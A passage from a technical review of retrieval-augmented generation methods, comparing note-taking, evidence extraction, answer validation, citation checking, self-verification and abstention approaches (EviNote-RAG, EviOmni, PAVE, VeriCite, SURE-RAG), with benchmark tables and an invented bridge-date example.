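Still, notes can determine whether retrieval helps. On WebQuestions, when one in five retrieved passages was noisy, the model that answered without notes scored slightly below the model without retrieval (39.95 against 40.29). With notes, the model scored slightly above the model without retrieval even when four in five passages were noisy.

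Notes also made the model abstain a little more often. On RealTimeQA, a set of questions about events after LLaMa-2's training, the share of "unknown" answers rose from 7.2% to 17.7% with random passages. With irrelevant passages from a real search, it rose only from 6.1% to 13.0%, and EM barely changed, from 15.6 to 15.7, leaving roughly seven questions in ten with an answer that didn't match the reference.

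Any writing before the answer might have helped, not just notes. Chain-of-thought prompting is the natural comparison because it tells the model to "think step by step" without specifying a form. Yu and colleagues tried both with GPT-4 on ordinary search results, where notes scored 65.7 and chain-of-thought scored 64.4. The difference is small, and the comparison covers only one old model and leaves out the noise-only condition, where notes had helped most. Notes also took 12.0 seconds, compared with 0.6 for a direct answer.

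### EviNote-RAG and the reward for a useful note

Training a model to imitate someone else's notes teaches it what notes look like, but doesn't test whether a particular note helped. *EviNote-RAG* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to add such a test. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, can search Wikipedia up to five times. After each search, it may write a note containing only evidence that supports an answer, marking key information with an asterisk and uncertain information with a minus sign. It must write at least one note before answering.

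Each attempt then earns a reward, where q is the quality of the last note:

- 1 + q if the answer is correct and the format is right;
- 0.1 + q if the answer is wrong but the format is right and the notes carry the proper marks;
- 0 otherwise.

DistilBERT, a small language model, calculates q by comparing the last note with a sentence that states the reference answer, such as "Jupiter is the answer to 'What is the largest planet in the solar system?'" The value of q is the model's confidence that the sentence follows from the note. It is high for a note that calls Jupiter the largest planet and low for one that only calls it a planet.

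If q runs from 0 to 1, as confidence scores normally do, a wrong answer after an excellent note can receive up to 1.1, while a right answer after a useless note receives 1.0. More seriously, DistilBERT never receives the passages. Suppose passage A is missing during training, but the model produces 1934 from memory. A note stating that the bridge opened in 1934 would score close to the maximum although no passage supports it, while a note correctly stating that the passages contain no reliable date would score close to zero. The reward therefore favours notes that contain the right answer, wherever the model got it. RARE at least compares the copied text with the gold reference.

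Dai, Wang and colleagues built EviNote-RAG on Search-R1, which learns to search using only a reward for correct answers, and added one component at a time. The scores below are F1, which here measures the word overlap between an answer and the reference. Only Natural Questions and HotpotQA resemble the training questions. HotpotQA, 2Wiki, Bamboogle and MuSiQue require the model to combine several facts.

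| Dataset | Search-R1 | Forced summaries | Optional summaries | Marked notes | Marked notes and q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 55.0 | 50.5 | 55.1 | 56.3 | 56.3 |
| HotpotQA | 46.4 | 42.3 | 56.0 | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| TriviaQA | 75.4 | 70.8 | 77.4 | 79.5 | 79.5 |
| PopQA | 49.8 | 47.2 | 50.0 | 52.4 | 49.1 |
| 2Wiki | 28.0 | 33.4 | 46.2 | 50.5 | 53.6 |
| Bamboogle | 37.7 | 33.8 | 49.6 | 44.0 | 52.8 |
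| MuSiQue | 27.4 | 27.4 | 28.0 | 31.7 | 33.6 |
| Mean | 45.7 | 43.6 | 51.8 | 52.8 | 54.4 |

The full system gained 8.7 points on average. Ordinary optional summaries accounted for 6.1 of those points, the marks for one, and the quality reward for 1.6. On HotpotQA, ordinary summaries scored higher than the full system, and on PopQA the quality reward lowered the score by 3.3 points. Most of these tests used 500 questions, and Bamboogle used only 125, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

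The model did worse with forced summaries than with no summaries on five of the seven datasets. In the forced version, it got no reward if it omitted a summary after any search. Dai, Wang and colleagues attribute the worse results to the resulting shortage of rewards, and another experiment supports them. When they gave wrong answers a small reward at random, one time in three, the mean rose from 43.6 to 46.9, slightly above Search-R1. Replacing the random reward with q, the measure of evidence quality, gave a mean of 46.2. So without the marked notes, q did about as well on average as random rewards. Its slightly lower mean is due entirely to Bamboogle, which has few questions. On the other six datasets, q was ahead by a little under one point on average.

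Search-R1's training also collapsed partway through, with its rewards falling and its outputs growing long and repetitive. Training with notes remained stable, so some of the benefit may come from steadier training rather than better checking.

### EviOmni reasons first, then extracts

EviNote-RAG's notes are meant to leave out everything that doesn't support an answer. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, warn that with this kind of filtering, a model may discard a detail it needs if it starts extracting before it has identified which details matter. In one of their examples, the question is who starred in a horror film by Lars von Trier. The passage names Willem Dafoe as the winner of the best actor award, but the evidence extracted this way mentions the award without his name.

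The EviOmni system (*Findings of ACL*, July 2026) first reasons about the question and each passage, then writes a short extract. A separate model answers from the extract without receiving the passages.

To test the idea before building the full system, Zhao and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 reason about 1,000 questions, write extracts and answer. They kept the roughly 620 examples with correct answers and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on them twice, once with the reasoning and once with the extracts alone. They then counted how often the new extracts contained the reference answer, using only questions whose passages contained it:

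| Dataset | Direct extract | Extract after reasoning | The reasoning itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 70.8% | 75.2% | 77.3% |
| HotpotQA | 60.6% | 67.7% | 71.5% |

Extracts written after reasoning contained the answer more often than direct extracts, especially on HotpotQA, though not for every question. On HotpotQA, the answer appeared only in the extract written after reasoning for 14.5% of questions, and only in the direct extract for 7.3%. Some answers also appeared in the reasoning but not in the extract that followed.

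The full system is trained with reinforcement learning on Natural Questions. For each attempt, the model produces three answers: one from the passages and the reasoning, one from the extract alone, and one from everything together. Answering from the extract alone prevents the model from relying on a passage that the extract left out. The average F1 of the three answers makes up 80% of the reward. The rest comes from following the format and from keeping the extract short and the reasoning longer than the extract.

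These are the EM scores, with the 7B model for the first three datasets and the 1.5B model for the last two:

| Dataset | All passages | Best direct extraction | Chain-of-thought | EviOmni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 48.8 | 45.0 | 44.5 | 47.0 |
| TriviaQA | 65.3 | 64.4 | 63.9 | 64.8 |
| HotpotQA | 25.8 | 25.8 | 27.3 | 28.0 |
| 2Wiki | 32.4 | 27.5 | 37.2 | 38.8 |
| MuSiQue | 11.8 | 8.4 | 16.0 | 18.0 |

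On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, giving the answering model every passage worked better than giving it EviOmni's extract. The extract's benefit there is its length, about 18 times shorter than the passages with the 7B model. EviOmni reduced errors on the three datasets whose questions combine several facts, but chain-of-thought prompting achieved most of that improvement without EviOmni's training. Reasoning seems to help more when the model has to combine passages than when one sentence holds the answer.

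EviOmni also lost less accuracy than FilCo, a direct extraction method, when Zhao and colleagues added up to eight irrelevant passages to the usual five. But they sampled these passages at random, so the test provides little evidence about how the methods handle hard negatives.

With EviOmni placed between Search-R1 and its search results, average EM rose from 36.3 to 37.4 for the 7B version and from 39.7 to 39.9 for the 32B version. Scores rose in six of the ten comparisons and fell in four. Without EviOmni, the 7B version of Search-R1 scored 30.8 EM on 2Wiki, compared with 24.4 in the EviNote-RAG experiments. The samples and training runs differed, but EviNote-RAG's largest gain may be partly due to a weak baseline.

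### Does reasoning first add unsupported claims?

The argument against having EviOmni reason before it extracts evidence is that the model may guess while reasoning, and a guess can end up in the extract looking like evidence. Zhao and colleagues ran ablations in which they removed parts of the reward and retrained the model, but these can't settle the question because every version still reasoned before extracting. The ablations changed which of the three answers earned a reward, and average EM stayed between 38.6 and 39.5.

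The experiment with 620 examples compares the two orders, but it only measures whether the answer's words appear in the extract. A model that half remembers an answer and writes it in the extract gets the same credit as one that found it in a passage. The reinforcement learning reward also scores answers without checking the extract against the passages.

One of Zhao and colleagues' examples shows that EviOmni can add unsupported claims to the evidence it extracts. The question asks which award a book based on the article "Is Google Making Us Stupid?" was a finalist for. EviOmni correctly states that the answer isn't in the passages, but adds that such articles often receive nominations for prizes like the National Magazine Award. No passage supports this, and the right answer is the Pulitzer Prize. Zhao and colleagues present the case as a success because EviOmni states that the evidence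 is missing. Search-R1 also answered "National Magazine Award", but in a run without EviOmni, so the extract didn't cause that error. However, the extract includes the same wrong guess in text that an answering model would use as evidence.

In another example, about the actor Shin Hyun-joon, the extract after reasoning describes the series *My Girl* as a follow-up to Shin's original work. The passage, as printed, calls it "their follow-up" and doesn't name Shin. The link apparently came from the reasoning, which matched a successful follow-up to the question.

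Direct extraction, which skips the reasoning, can also produce claims that the passage doesn't support. In a third example, the passage mentions the composers Michael Tippett and Benjamin Britten, and the direct extract credits Britten with Tippett's opera *The Midsummer Marriage*.

On this evidence, reasoning first helps small models keep the clues they need, particularly for multi-step questions. The number of unsupported claims it adds is still unknown. Researchers could measure this by training two extractors with the same reinforcement learning, one with reasoning and one without, and comparing every sentence of their extracts with the passages.

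### How an error in a note reaches the answer

Suppose the model's note on passage B reads "the Tessary Bridge opened in 1911" and omits "in Lower Hollin". A careful reader could dismiss passage B as a distractor, but the note turns it into a third claim about the right bridge, competing with 1934 and 1926. If the model then prefers the guidebook to the engineer's report, it answers 1911 and can cite the note as support.

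In Chain-of-Note and EviNote-RAG, the passages remain in the prompt, so the model can still use the town's name, though its note now suggests the opposite conclusion. In EviOmni, the answering model receives only the extract, which no longer includes the name. Omissions cause similar problems. If the extract leaves out the year from passage A, as the direct extract left out Willem Dafoe, the blog's 1926 may be the only date left for the right bridge.

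A model can also use its note to settle on one meaning of an ambiguous question. In one EviNote-RAG example, the question is who won the Oscar for Best Picture in 1976. The model's note interprets this as the award for films from 1976, which was presented in 1977, so the answer is *Rocky*. If the user meant the ceremony held in 1976, the answer would be *One Flew Over the Cuckoo's Nest*. The model can't tell from the passages which meaning the user intended, so it should have marked its interpretation as uncertain in the note.

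A reader can catch the 1911 error by comparing the note with passage B. The editing test would also reveal it. If someone changes "Lower Hollin" to "Port Venn" in the passage and the note stays the same, the model wasn't using the town's name. Neither EviNote-RAG's reward nor EviOmni's includes such a comparison, but premise lists with support scores do.

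## Extracting premises and tying the answer to them

A support score measures how well the evidence backs an answer. *PAVE* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has a model list the facts it will rely on and score its draft answer against that list. *VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) instead checks each sentence against the passage itself. If a model copies a fact wrongly onto its list, a score based only on the list won't reveal the mistake.

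### How PAVE works

PAVE (Premise-Grounded Answer Validation and Editing) starts once the search has returned its passages, and it needs no training. One language model carries out every step, with a separate prompt for each:

1. The model turns the passages into a list of atomic facts, F. Each fact is a short statement that makes sense alone and bears on the question. Ideally, a rule, its condition and its exception become three separate facts.
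2. From F, the model writes a draft answer, a₀, and a short rationale, r₀.
3. The model then acts as a scorer and rates how well F supports the draft. The score, s, runs from 0 to 1.
4. If s reaches a fixed threshold, τ, the draft becomes the final answer. If not, the model revises it.

With q for the question and U for the revision step, the rule is:

final answer = a₀, if s ≥ τ

final answer = U(q, F, a₀, r₀, s), if s < τ

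For the bridge question, F might contain three facts:

- The town engineer's report for 1934 records that the Tessary Bridge in Port Venn opened on 12 May 1934.
- A newspaper of 1931 expected the bridge to open in 1932.
- A travel blog gives 1926 as the year the bridge opened.

The guidebook and the swimming pool page contribute nothing. Suppose the model drafts "1926" because the blog states that year plainly. The engineer's report contradicts the draft, so the scorer gives it 0.4. That is below the threshold of 0.7, so the model revises the answer to "1934". A first draft of "1934" might have scored 0.9 and gone to the user without revision. These numbers are invented. Huang and colleagues do not publish their threshold or how often drafts fell below it.

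The model writes its draft before the scorer checks anything, so PAVE's check comes before the final answer but not before all generation.

After the first step, the model drafts, scores and revises from F alone, without looking at the passages again. If the model leaves the engineer's report out of F, a draft of "1926" might score 0.95 and pass, even though the search found passage A. PAVE also doesn't score the revised answer, so a bad revision reaches the user unchecked. The reader gets a record of the facts, the draft, the score and the final answer, and could discover the missing report by comparing the facts with the passages.

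### What the ablation compared

Huang and colleagues tested PAVE with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on 1,000 questions from each of two datasets. PubMedQA asks biomedical questions whose answer is yes, no or maybe. In SQuAD, which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built from Wikipedia articles, every answer is a segment of a supplied passage. These are the percentages of correct answers:

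| Method | PubMedQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer from the passages | 71.2 | 62.4 |
| Atomic facts with importance weights | 69.8 | 47.7 |
| Support scoring over raw passages | 71.9 | 63.6 |
| PAVE | 73.3 | 95.1 |

Scoring a draft against the raw passages barely helped. Importance weights, which rate how much each fact matters, lowered accuracy on both datasets, perhaps because they amplify mistakes in the extracted facts. PAVE's gain on PubMedQA was 21 questions in 1,000, some of which could be due to chance.

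The ablation lacks a version that extracts facts and answers from them without weights or scores, so it can't show whether PAVE's gain on SQuAD requires the scorer. The gain might come mostly from drafting the answer from a short list of facts.

### Where the 32.7 points on SQuAD came from

The 62.4% baseline looks low for a task where the passage always contains the answer. Rajpurkar and colleagues reported a human F1 of 86.8% in 2016. Huang and colleagues measured accuracy, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is a reason to examine the baseline's errors.

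Huang and colleagues compared PAVE with support scoring over raw passages on 100 of the SQuAD questions. PAVE corrected 23 of the other method's 25 errors and introduced one new error. The median answer length also fell from 71 tokens to 2, matching the reference answers, so part of the gain may come from answer format. PAVE has the model give its rationale separately, which alone could have kept explanations out of the answer.

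How much this matters depends on how answers were marked. Answers counted as correct if they were equivalent to the reference, even if the wording differed. But the paper doesn't explain how an answer was marked when the right phrase appeared inside a 71-token explanation.

Answer format can have a large effect on SQuAD scores. In *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023), gpt-3.5-turbo's F1 rose from about 55 with no worked example in the prompt to about 80 with one. A single example can show the model how short an answer should be, but it can't teach it much about other passages. F1 penalises extra words, so the effect on PAVE's labels may be smaller. Huang and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which is the direct-answer baseline with an instruction to reply in a few words.

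Short answers can also look better grounded than they are. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) had a system answer 50 questions concisely, neutrally and at length, and a GPT-5.1 judge scored how well the context supported each answer. Concise answers scored 0.179 higher than long ones on average, but after adjustment for length, long answers scored 0.110 higher. A short answer makes fewer claims for a judge to reject, which could also raise PAVE's support score.

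The 95.1% score is also weak evidence of how PAVE performs under high noise. SQuAD supplies a passage containing the answer, and PubMedQA supplies the abstract of a relevant study. Huang and colleagues added no distractors and reported no noise ratio. They also ran PAVE on a larger set of 5,000 SQuAD questions, where it scored 92.8%, but they did not run the baseline on that set.

PAVE makes three model calls per question, plus a fourth when it revises, while a direct answer takes one. The later calls probably use less compute than the first because they process the list instead of the full passages.

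### Setting the threshold for a revision

A low threshold lets wrong drafts through, while a high one sends correct drafts to be rewritten, and a rewrite can spoil them. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Verification Hurts*, worked out when the exchange is worth it. They divide a complete answer into the separate facts it must state. If m is the share of those facts that a draft gets wrong or omits, f the share of the missed facts that revision recovers, and d the share of the correct facts that it damages, the expected change is:

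G(m) = m·f − (1 − m)·d

Revision breaks even when m, the share of the draft that is wrong, equals d / (f + d), where f is the share of wrong content that revision fixes and d is the share of correct content it damages. On FinQA, a test of calculations from financial reports, f averaged 0.068 and d averaged 0.081 when the models revised every draft, so revising helps only if more than about 54% of the draft is wrong. If 30% is wrong, revising is expected to lower the share of correct content by 3.6 percentage points. Leaving a draft alone can therefore be better even when the system has correctly detected an error in it.

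Guo and colleagues had three open models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Mistral-Small-24B, check their own drafts. A general instruction to check and revise lowered FinQA accuracy for all three, though only by four to six questions out of 1,147. Across all tests, the instruction recovered 8.1% of the missed facts and damaged 6.7% of the correct ones.

In one of their examples, a draft puts two figures from a company filing in each other's columns. A vague check only tests whether both figures appear in the filing, so the error remains. The check "Does 1911 appear in the passages?" would fail on the bridge question in the same way.

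Their own method, Calibrated Answer Repair (CAR), estimates m and revises only when m is above the break-even point. It directs the model to the relevant text and limits what the model may change. CAR recovered 14.6% of missed facts and damaged 2.1% of correct ones, using 1.54 calls per question after the draft. However, it needs hundreds or thousands of labelled questions to estimate f and d.

One of the tests, FinRank, mixes supporting passages with hard negatives, which are similar passages from company filings. An answer counts only if it is correct and cites a gold passage. CAR raised Qwen3-14B's score from 31.1% to 35.6%. When Guo and colleagues removed the limit on edits, the score fell to 27.4%, below that of the original drafts. FinRank has only 135 questions, so each one changes the score by about 0.7 points, but removing the limit also hurt performance in a larger test on FinQA.

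### How VeriCite ties sentences to sources

VeriCite checks whether a passage entails a statement, meaning that anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the statement. Passage B entails that the Tessary Bridge in Lower Hollin opened in 1911, but not that the one in Port Venn did. Passage C entails that a newspaper expected an opening in 1932, but not that the bridge opened then. Qian and colleagues run the check with TRUE, an 11-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained for this purpose.

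The method has three stages:

1. The model answers from all the passages and cites them by number. TRUE compares each statement with the passages it cites, and the system discards statements that they don't entail.
2. The model looks at each passage separately and decides whether it is useful. From each useful passage it extracts evidence by answering the question from that passage alone. TRUE checks the extracted statements too, and the system attaches the passage's number to each one that passes.
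3. The model combines the surviving statements into one answer, removing repetition and reusing the source numbers.

In the last stage, the model therefore doesn't have to recall where a fact came from. TRUE compares the extracts with the original passages, so it can also detect a note that has dropped the words "in Lower Hollin", which PAVE's scorer and EviOmni's answering model can't do.

The travel blog, passage E, passes every stage because it is useful, the model can extract 1926 from it, and it entails the extract. The final prompt would then contain 1934 with a marker for passage A and 1926 with a marker for passage E. VeriCite's last stage instructs the model to summarise the statements and merge their citations, but gives no rule for choosing between them. The answer could be either year, with an accurate citation, because an entailment check tests only whether the passage supports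 the statement, not whether the statement is true.

With five passages, the procedure needs seven to twelve calls to the main model, plus the entailment checks. The number of calls depends on how many passages are classified as useful.

### Citations improved, but correctness hardly changed

Qian and colleagues tested five open models on HotpotQA, MuSiQue, ASQA and ELI5. ASQA contains ambiguous factual questions, and ELI5 contains "how" and "why" questions from Reddit. The correctness score measures how much of the reference answer appears in the response. Citation F1 combines the share of statements that their citations fully support with the share of citations that are relevant. The baseline below is a prompt that only gives the model the passages and asks for an answer with citations. The averages give each question equal weight.

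| Model | Correctness, plain prompt | Correctness, VeriCite | Citation F1, plain prompt | Citation F1, VeriCite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 44.4 | 56.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23.2 | 23.8 | 50.0 | 57.2 |
| GLM-4-9B | 27.8 | 28.2 | 43.8 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.0 | 27.7 | 48.2 | 59.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 30.6 | 30.6 | 47.2 | 57.6 |

With VeriCite, citation F1 rose by 6 to 12 points, while correctness changed by less than one point in either direction. With Llama3 and Gemma-2, a method that fine-tunes the model to cite gave more correct answers than VeriCite, but its citations were much worse.

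The flat averages combine opposite results on different kinds of question. VeriCite raised correctness for all five models on ASQA but lowered it for all five on ELI5, by 1.4 to 2.2 points. Explanations often need claims that aren't explicit in any passage, and a strict check may delete those claims even when they are correct. This is a guess, because Qian and colleagues ran their ablations only on ASQA.

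There, with Llama3-8B, removing the entailment check lowered citation F1 from 77.7 to 68.9 but left correctness at 41.6. Removing the passage-by-passage extraction lowered correctness to 38.6, close to the plain prompt's 38.4. So the extraction made answers more complete, and the entailment check improved their citations.

VeriCite's citation scores are probably somewhat inflated, because it filters its statements with TRUE, the same model that later grades them. The scores come from the ALCE benchmark. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, with TRUE as the grader. Gao and colleagues measured the effect of this kind of overlap when they had ChatGPT write four answers and kept the one TRUE scored highest. TRUE overstated the resulting improvement on both datasets tested, though most of it was real. On ASQA, the share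 of fully supported statements rose by 8.6 points according to TRUE but only 4.6 according to human annotators. On ELI5, the rises were 10.2 and 8.9 points.

In one experiment, Qian and colleagues replaced TRUE with DeepSeek-R1 as the filter for 200 ASQA questions. Citation F1 was 79.2, compared with 80.1 when TRUE did the filtering, so the high score doesn't depend on using one model for both jobs.

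Even when scored with TRUE, about 19% of the final statements from Llama3-8B on ASQA lacked full support from their citations, although the system was supposed to pass only supported statements to the last stage. That stage puts the original passages back into the prompt, and no entailment check follows it. Rewriting may introduce new claims or attach a citation marker to the wrong claim.

### A scorer that shares the writer's errors

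In the same 200-question test, Qian and colleagues also let Llama3-8B check its own statements. Citation F1 fell to 73.0, and correctness dropped by about one point. Llama3-8B may simply be a weak checker, but a model may also have particular trouble catching its own errors, because whatever led it to misread a passage can mislead it again.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separated these two explanations using medical images. Six small open models judged wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had written them. After adjustment for each judge's leniency and how convincing each writer's errors were, a judge's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it had written the answer itself.

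Hiding the answer and having the model solve the problem again didn't help much, since it reached the same or a compatible wrong answer in 79% of cases. A narrower check by Jin and colleagues worked better. The model identified a visual detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative, then looked for that detail without seeing either answer. This check withdrew approval from 23.9% of the wrong answers the model had accepted, and from 12.1% of the right ones. In the bridge example, a similar check would ask which town the bridge is in according to passage B, without mentioning 1911.

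Tests on text problems mostly give similar results. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on mathematics, logic and knowledge questions without retrieved documents. They measured how much accuracy rose when they counted only the answers a checker approved. The gain was smallest when models checked themselves and largest when the checker came from another model family. Models that solved the problems better were more likely to approve their own wrong answers. A separate self-check may add little to reasoning models, because many already check themselves while they work. Lu and colleagues found signs of this in 96% of Qwen3's outputs, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama3 and Qwen2.5.

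Not all models show this bias. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compared texts of equal quality and found that eight models favoured their own text, nine disfavoured it and three were close to neutral. Favouring one's own style is also different from overlooking one's own errors. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests the checking of steps in mathematical proofs, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at spotting errors in its own work, while Claude Sonnet 4 marked most steps correct regardless of which model had written them.

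If PAVE used a scorer from another company, it would need to give that scorer the passages to catch a misread date, and even then the scorer might repeat the mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models agree on their errors more often. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed.

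Part of the check can run without a language model. In *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (2026), a model extracts values from test records and must supply a word-for-word quotation for each one. Ordinary software then searches the records for each quotation and blanks the value if the quotation is missing. This reliably exposes invented quotations, although the instruction to quote also caused some new extraction errors. A simple text match would still accept "opened in 1911" as evidence about Port Venn, because those words are in the guidebook. To catch that error, the software would also have to require the quotation to include the town's name.

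## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to answer

A quotation check confirms that an answer's words appear in the passages, but the passages may still lack a fact needed to answer the question. PAVE's support score can catch this indirectly, since a draft that relies on a missing fact should score low. Other methods test directly whether the passages together contain enough information.

### Relevant passages with a missing fact

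Suppose a user asks in what year the designer of Port Venn's Tessary Bridge died. Answering takes two steps, first finding the designer and then finding the year of death. The search returns three passages, invented like the others:

- A history of the bridge: Ilse Marren designed the Tessary Bridge in Port Venn.
- A profile of Marren: she retired in 1948 after thirty years with the firm of Marren and Brandt.
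- An obituary of Otto Brandt, Marren's business partner, who died in 1952.

A model that judged each passage separately would probably keep all three, because each is somewhat relevant to the question, but none gives the year Marren died. The search may have missed her obituary because the question doesn't contain her name and the obituary may not mention the bridge. The model might answer 1952, when it should report that the date is missing or search again using her name.

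Under a widely used definition from *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of passages is sufficient if someone could give a plausible, definitive answer from the information in it. The answer doesn't have to be true, so the travel blog alone would count as sufficient evidence that the bridge opened in 1926. A sufficiency check therefore doesn't protect against a lone false document.

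Joren and colleagues also found that models are less likely to abstain when given passages. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without passages but on only 18.6% with them. Much of that drop is appropriate, because the passages often contained the answer. But when the passages were insufficient, the tested models tended to answer wrongly more often than they abstained.

### How well models notice the gap

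Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) tested this judgement in *INTEGROUND* on 1,625 claims that each need several pieces of evidence. The claims came from EntailmentBank (elementary science), WiCE (statements from Wikipedia), and question-answer pairs from HotpotQA and MuSiQue that they rewrote as statements. Each claim appeared with complete evidence, complete evidence plus distractors, a random part of the evidence, or a largely unhelpful mixture. The model had to say whether the evidence established the claim, so guessing would score 50%.

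Distractors made little difference, but the models often failed to notice missing evidence. On the science claims, GPT-4o correctly rejected 34.4% of the incomplete evidence sets, Claude 3 Sonnet 16.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.9%. Cheng and colleagues conclude that models rationalise, filling the gap from parametric knowledge and then treating the claim as proven. One claim was that the northern hemisphere has the most sunlight in summer. When the only evidence was that the northern hemisphere is a hemisphere of the Earth, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B still judged the claim established.

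Some of these errors are less serious than that one. The complete evidence for the same claim includes the statement that a hemisphere is a kind of place. If only that statement were missing, most people would still accept the claim, but the test would count accepting it as an error.

On MuSiQue, the models mostly made the opposite error of rejecting complete evidence. GPT-4o rejected 84.2% of incomplete sets but accepted only 48.0% of complete ones. *IterCOMP* (2026), a study of shortening prompts for multi-step questions, similarly found that Llama-3.1-8B recognised complete evidence for 86.5% of two-step questions but only 47.3% of four-step questions. So these older models were too quick to accept evidence about familiar science, but they often rejected complete evidence when a question depended on a long chain of specific facts.

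Cheng and colleagues also gave GPT-4o three prompts. The basic prompt only asked for a verdict. The structured one told the model to check relevance, completeness and redundancy first, and the third told it to think step by step. These are the percentages of correct verdicts:

| Source and evidence | Basic | Structured | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank, complete | 97.4 | 88.2 | 88.8 |
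| EntailmentBank, incomplete | 34.4 | 62.9 | 57.4 |
| WiCE, complete | 68.4 | 49.8 | 53.0 |
| WiCE, incomplete | 85.3 | 96.8 | 90.9 |
| HotpotQA, complete | 82.2 | 79.4 | 78.4 |
| HotpotQA, incomplete | 74.8 | 87.4 | 79.6 |
| MuSiQue, complete | 48.0 | 44.6 | 51.4 |
| MuSiQue, incomplete | 84.2 | 90.8 | 88.0 |

Both longer prompts helped GPT-4o notice gaps in the evidence, but they usually also made it reject complete evidence more often. No prompt was best on all four sources. GPT-4o caught more gaps with the structured prompt than with the step-by-step prompt on every source, which suggests that telling the model what to check works better than asking it to reason more in general.

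A model may answer a question even after recognizing that information is missing. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models, without retrieval, on mathematical, scientific and medical questions that lacked essential information. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B noted the problem in its reasoning trace for 45.3% of the questions but abstained on only 18.6%. Gu and colleagues then trained it to judge whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it wasn't. Abstention rose to 88.5%, and average output on these questions fell from 2,606 tokens to 349, so an early check can replace long reasoning. However, the share of complete questions the model answered correctly fell from 91.8% to 86.8%.

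### Selective accuracy and coverage

Because a stricter check usually blocks some good answers, judging it takes two numbers:

coverage = questions answered / questions asked

selective accuracy = correct answers / questions answered

Suppose two systems, North and South, each receive 100 questions. North answers 80 and gets 60 right. South answers 20 and gets 18 right. South makes two errors and North makes 20, so South looks much safer. The table adds two ways of making North answer only 20 questions as well:

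| System | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 60 | 20 | 80% | 75% |
| North, keeping 20 answers at random | 15 | 5 | 20% | 75% |
| North, keeping its 20 most confident answers | 19 | 1 | 20% | 95% |
| South | 18 | 2 | 20% | 90% |

Discarding three quarters of North's answers at random cuts its errors from 20 to five without any checking. Selective accuracy stays at 75%, which shows that the remaining answers are no more reliable. But selective accuracy can also mislead. South's 90% beats North's 75% only because South answers fewer questions, and North is more accurate at equal coverage.

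A low error rate can also be misleading in real tests. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested over 30 models on questions with flawed evidence, such as missing or contradictory facts. In the single-document version, GPT-4o wrongly answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but refused more than 60% of those it should have answered.

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, compared three small models on passages edited to support a wrong answer. Phi-4-mini was misled least often, but it also answered least often when the evidence was good. After adjustment for its lower answer rate, it did no better than Qwen2.5-7B, with both at about 48%. Setiawan also tried making the models abstain when their answer from the passages conflicted with a confident answer from memory. The share of misleading cases they answered fell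 from 41.6% to 13.3%, but much of that drop came from answering less overall, as their answer rate on good evidence also fell from 79.3% to 33.4%.

One way to avoid rewarding models that always answer or always abstain is to test each question with increasing amounts of evidence. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (Sato, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) gave credit only if the model first answered when the evidence became sufficient, so both kinds of model score zero. After training on such sequences, Qwen2.5-3B switched from abstaining to answering at the right point for 80.7% of questions, compared with 78.1% for the best alternative training method.

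Refusing whenever the evidence is insufficient also loses some correct answers. The leading models tested by Joren and colleagues still answered 35–62% of questions correctly without sufficient evidence, often from memory or by a lucky guess. A system might keep those answers if only correctness matters, but should withhold them or label them as unsupported if its answers must be grounded in the evidence.

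### How SURE-RAG judges a set of passages

*SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) uses a separate checker that receives a question, a candidate answer and the retrieved passages. The checker predicts whether the passages support the answer, refute it or are insufficient to decide. The system gives the answer only when the checker predicts that the passages support it.

The simplest approach would score each passage separately and take the highest score or the average. The highest score lets one convincing passage approve an answer even if another step is missing. With the average, several neutral passages can drown out a clear contradiction. SURE-RAG keeps more information about the whole set:

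1. DeBERTa, a small language model, reads the question, the candidate answer and one passage. It estimates the probabilities that the passage supports the answer, refutes it or does neither.
2. A program summarises these estimates across all passages. It records whether any passage supports the answer, the strongest support and refutation, the average neutrality, and how far the passages disagree or conflict. It can also include uncertainty from the search.
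3. Logistic regression, which is a weighted sum converted into probabilities, predicts one of the three labels.
4. The system subtracts a penalty for uncertainty and decides whether to answer.

The score in the last step is:

s = P(supported) − β·u

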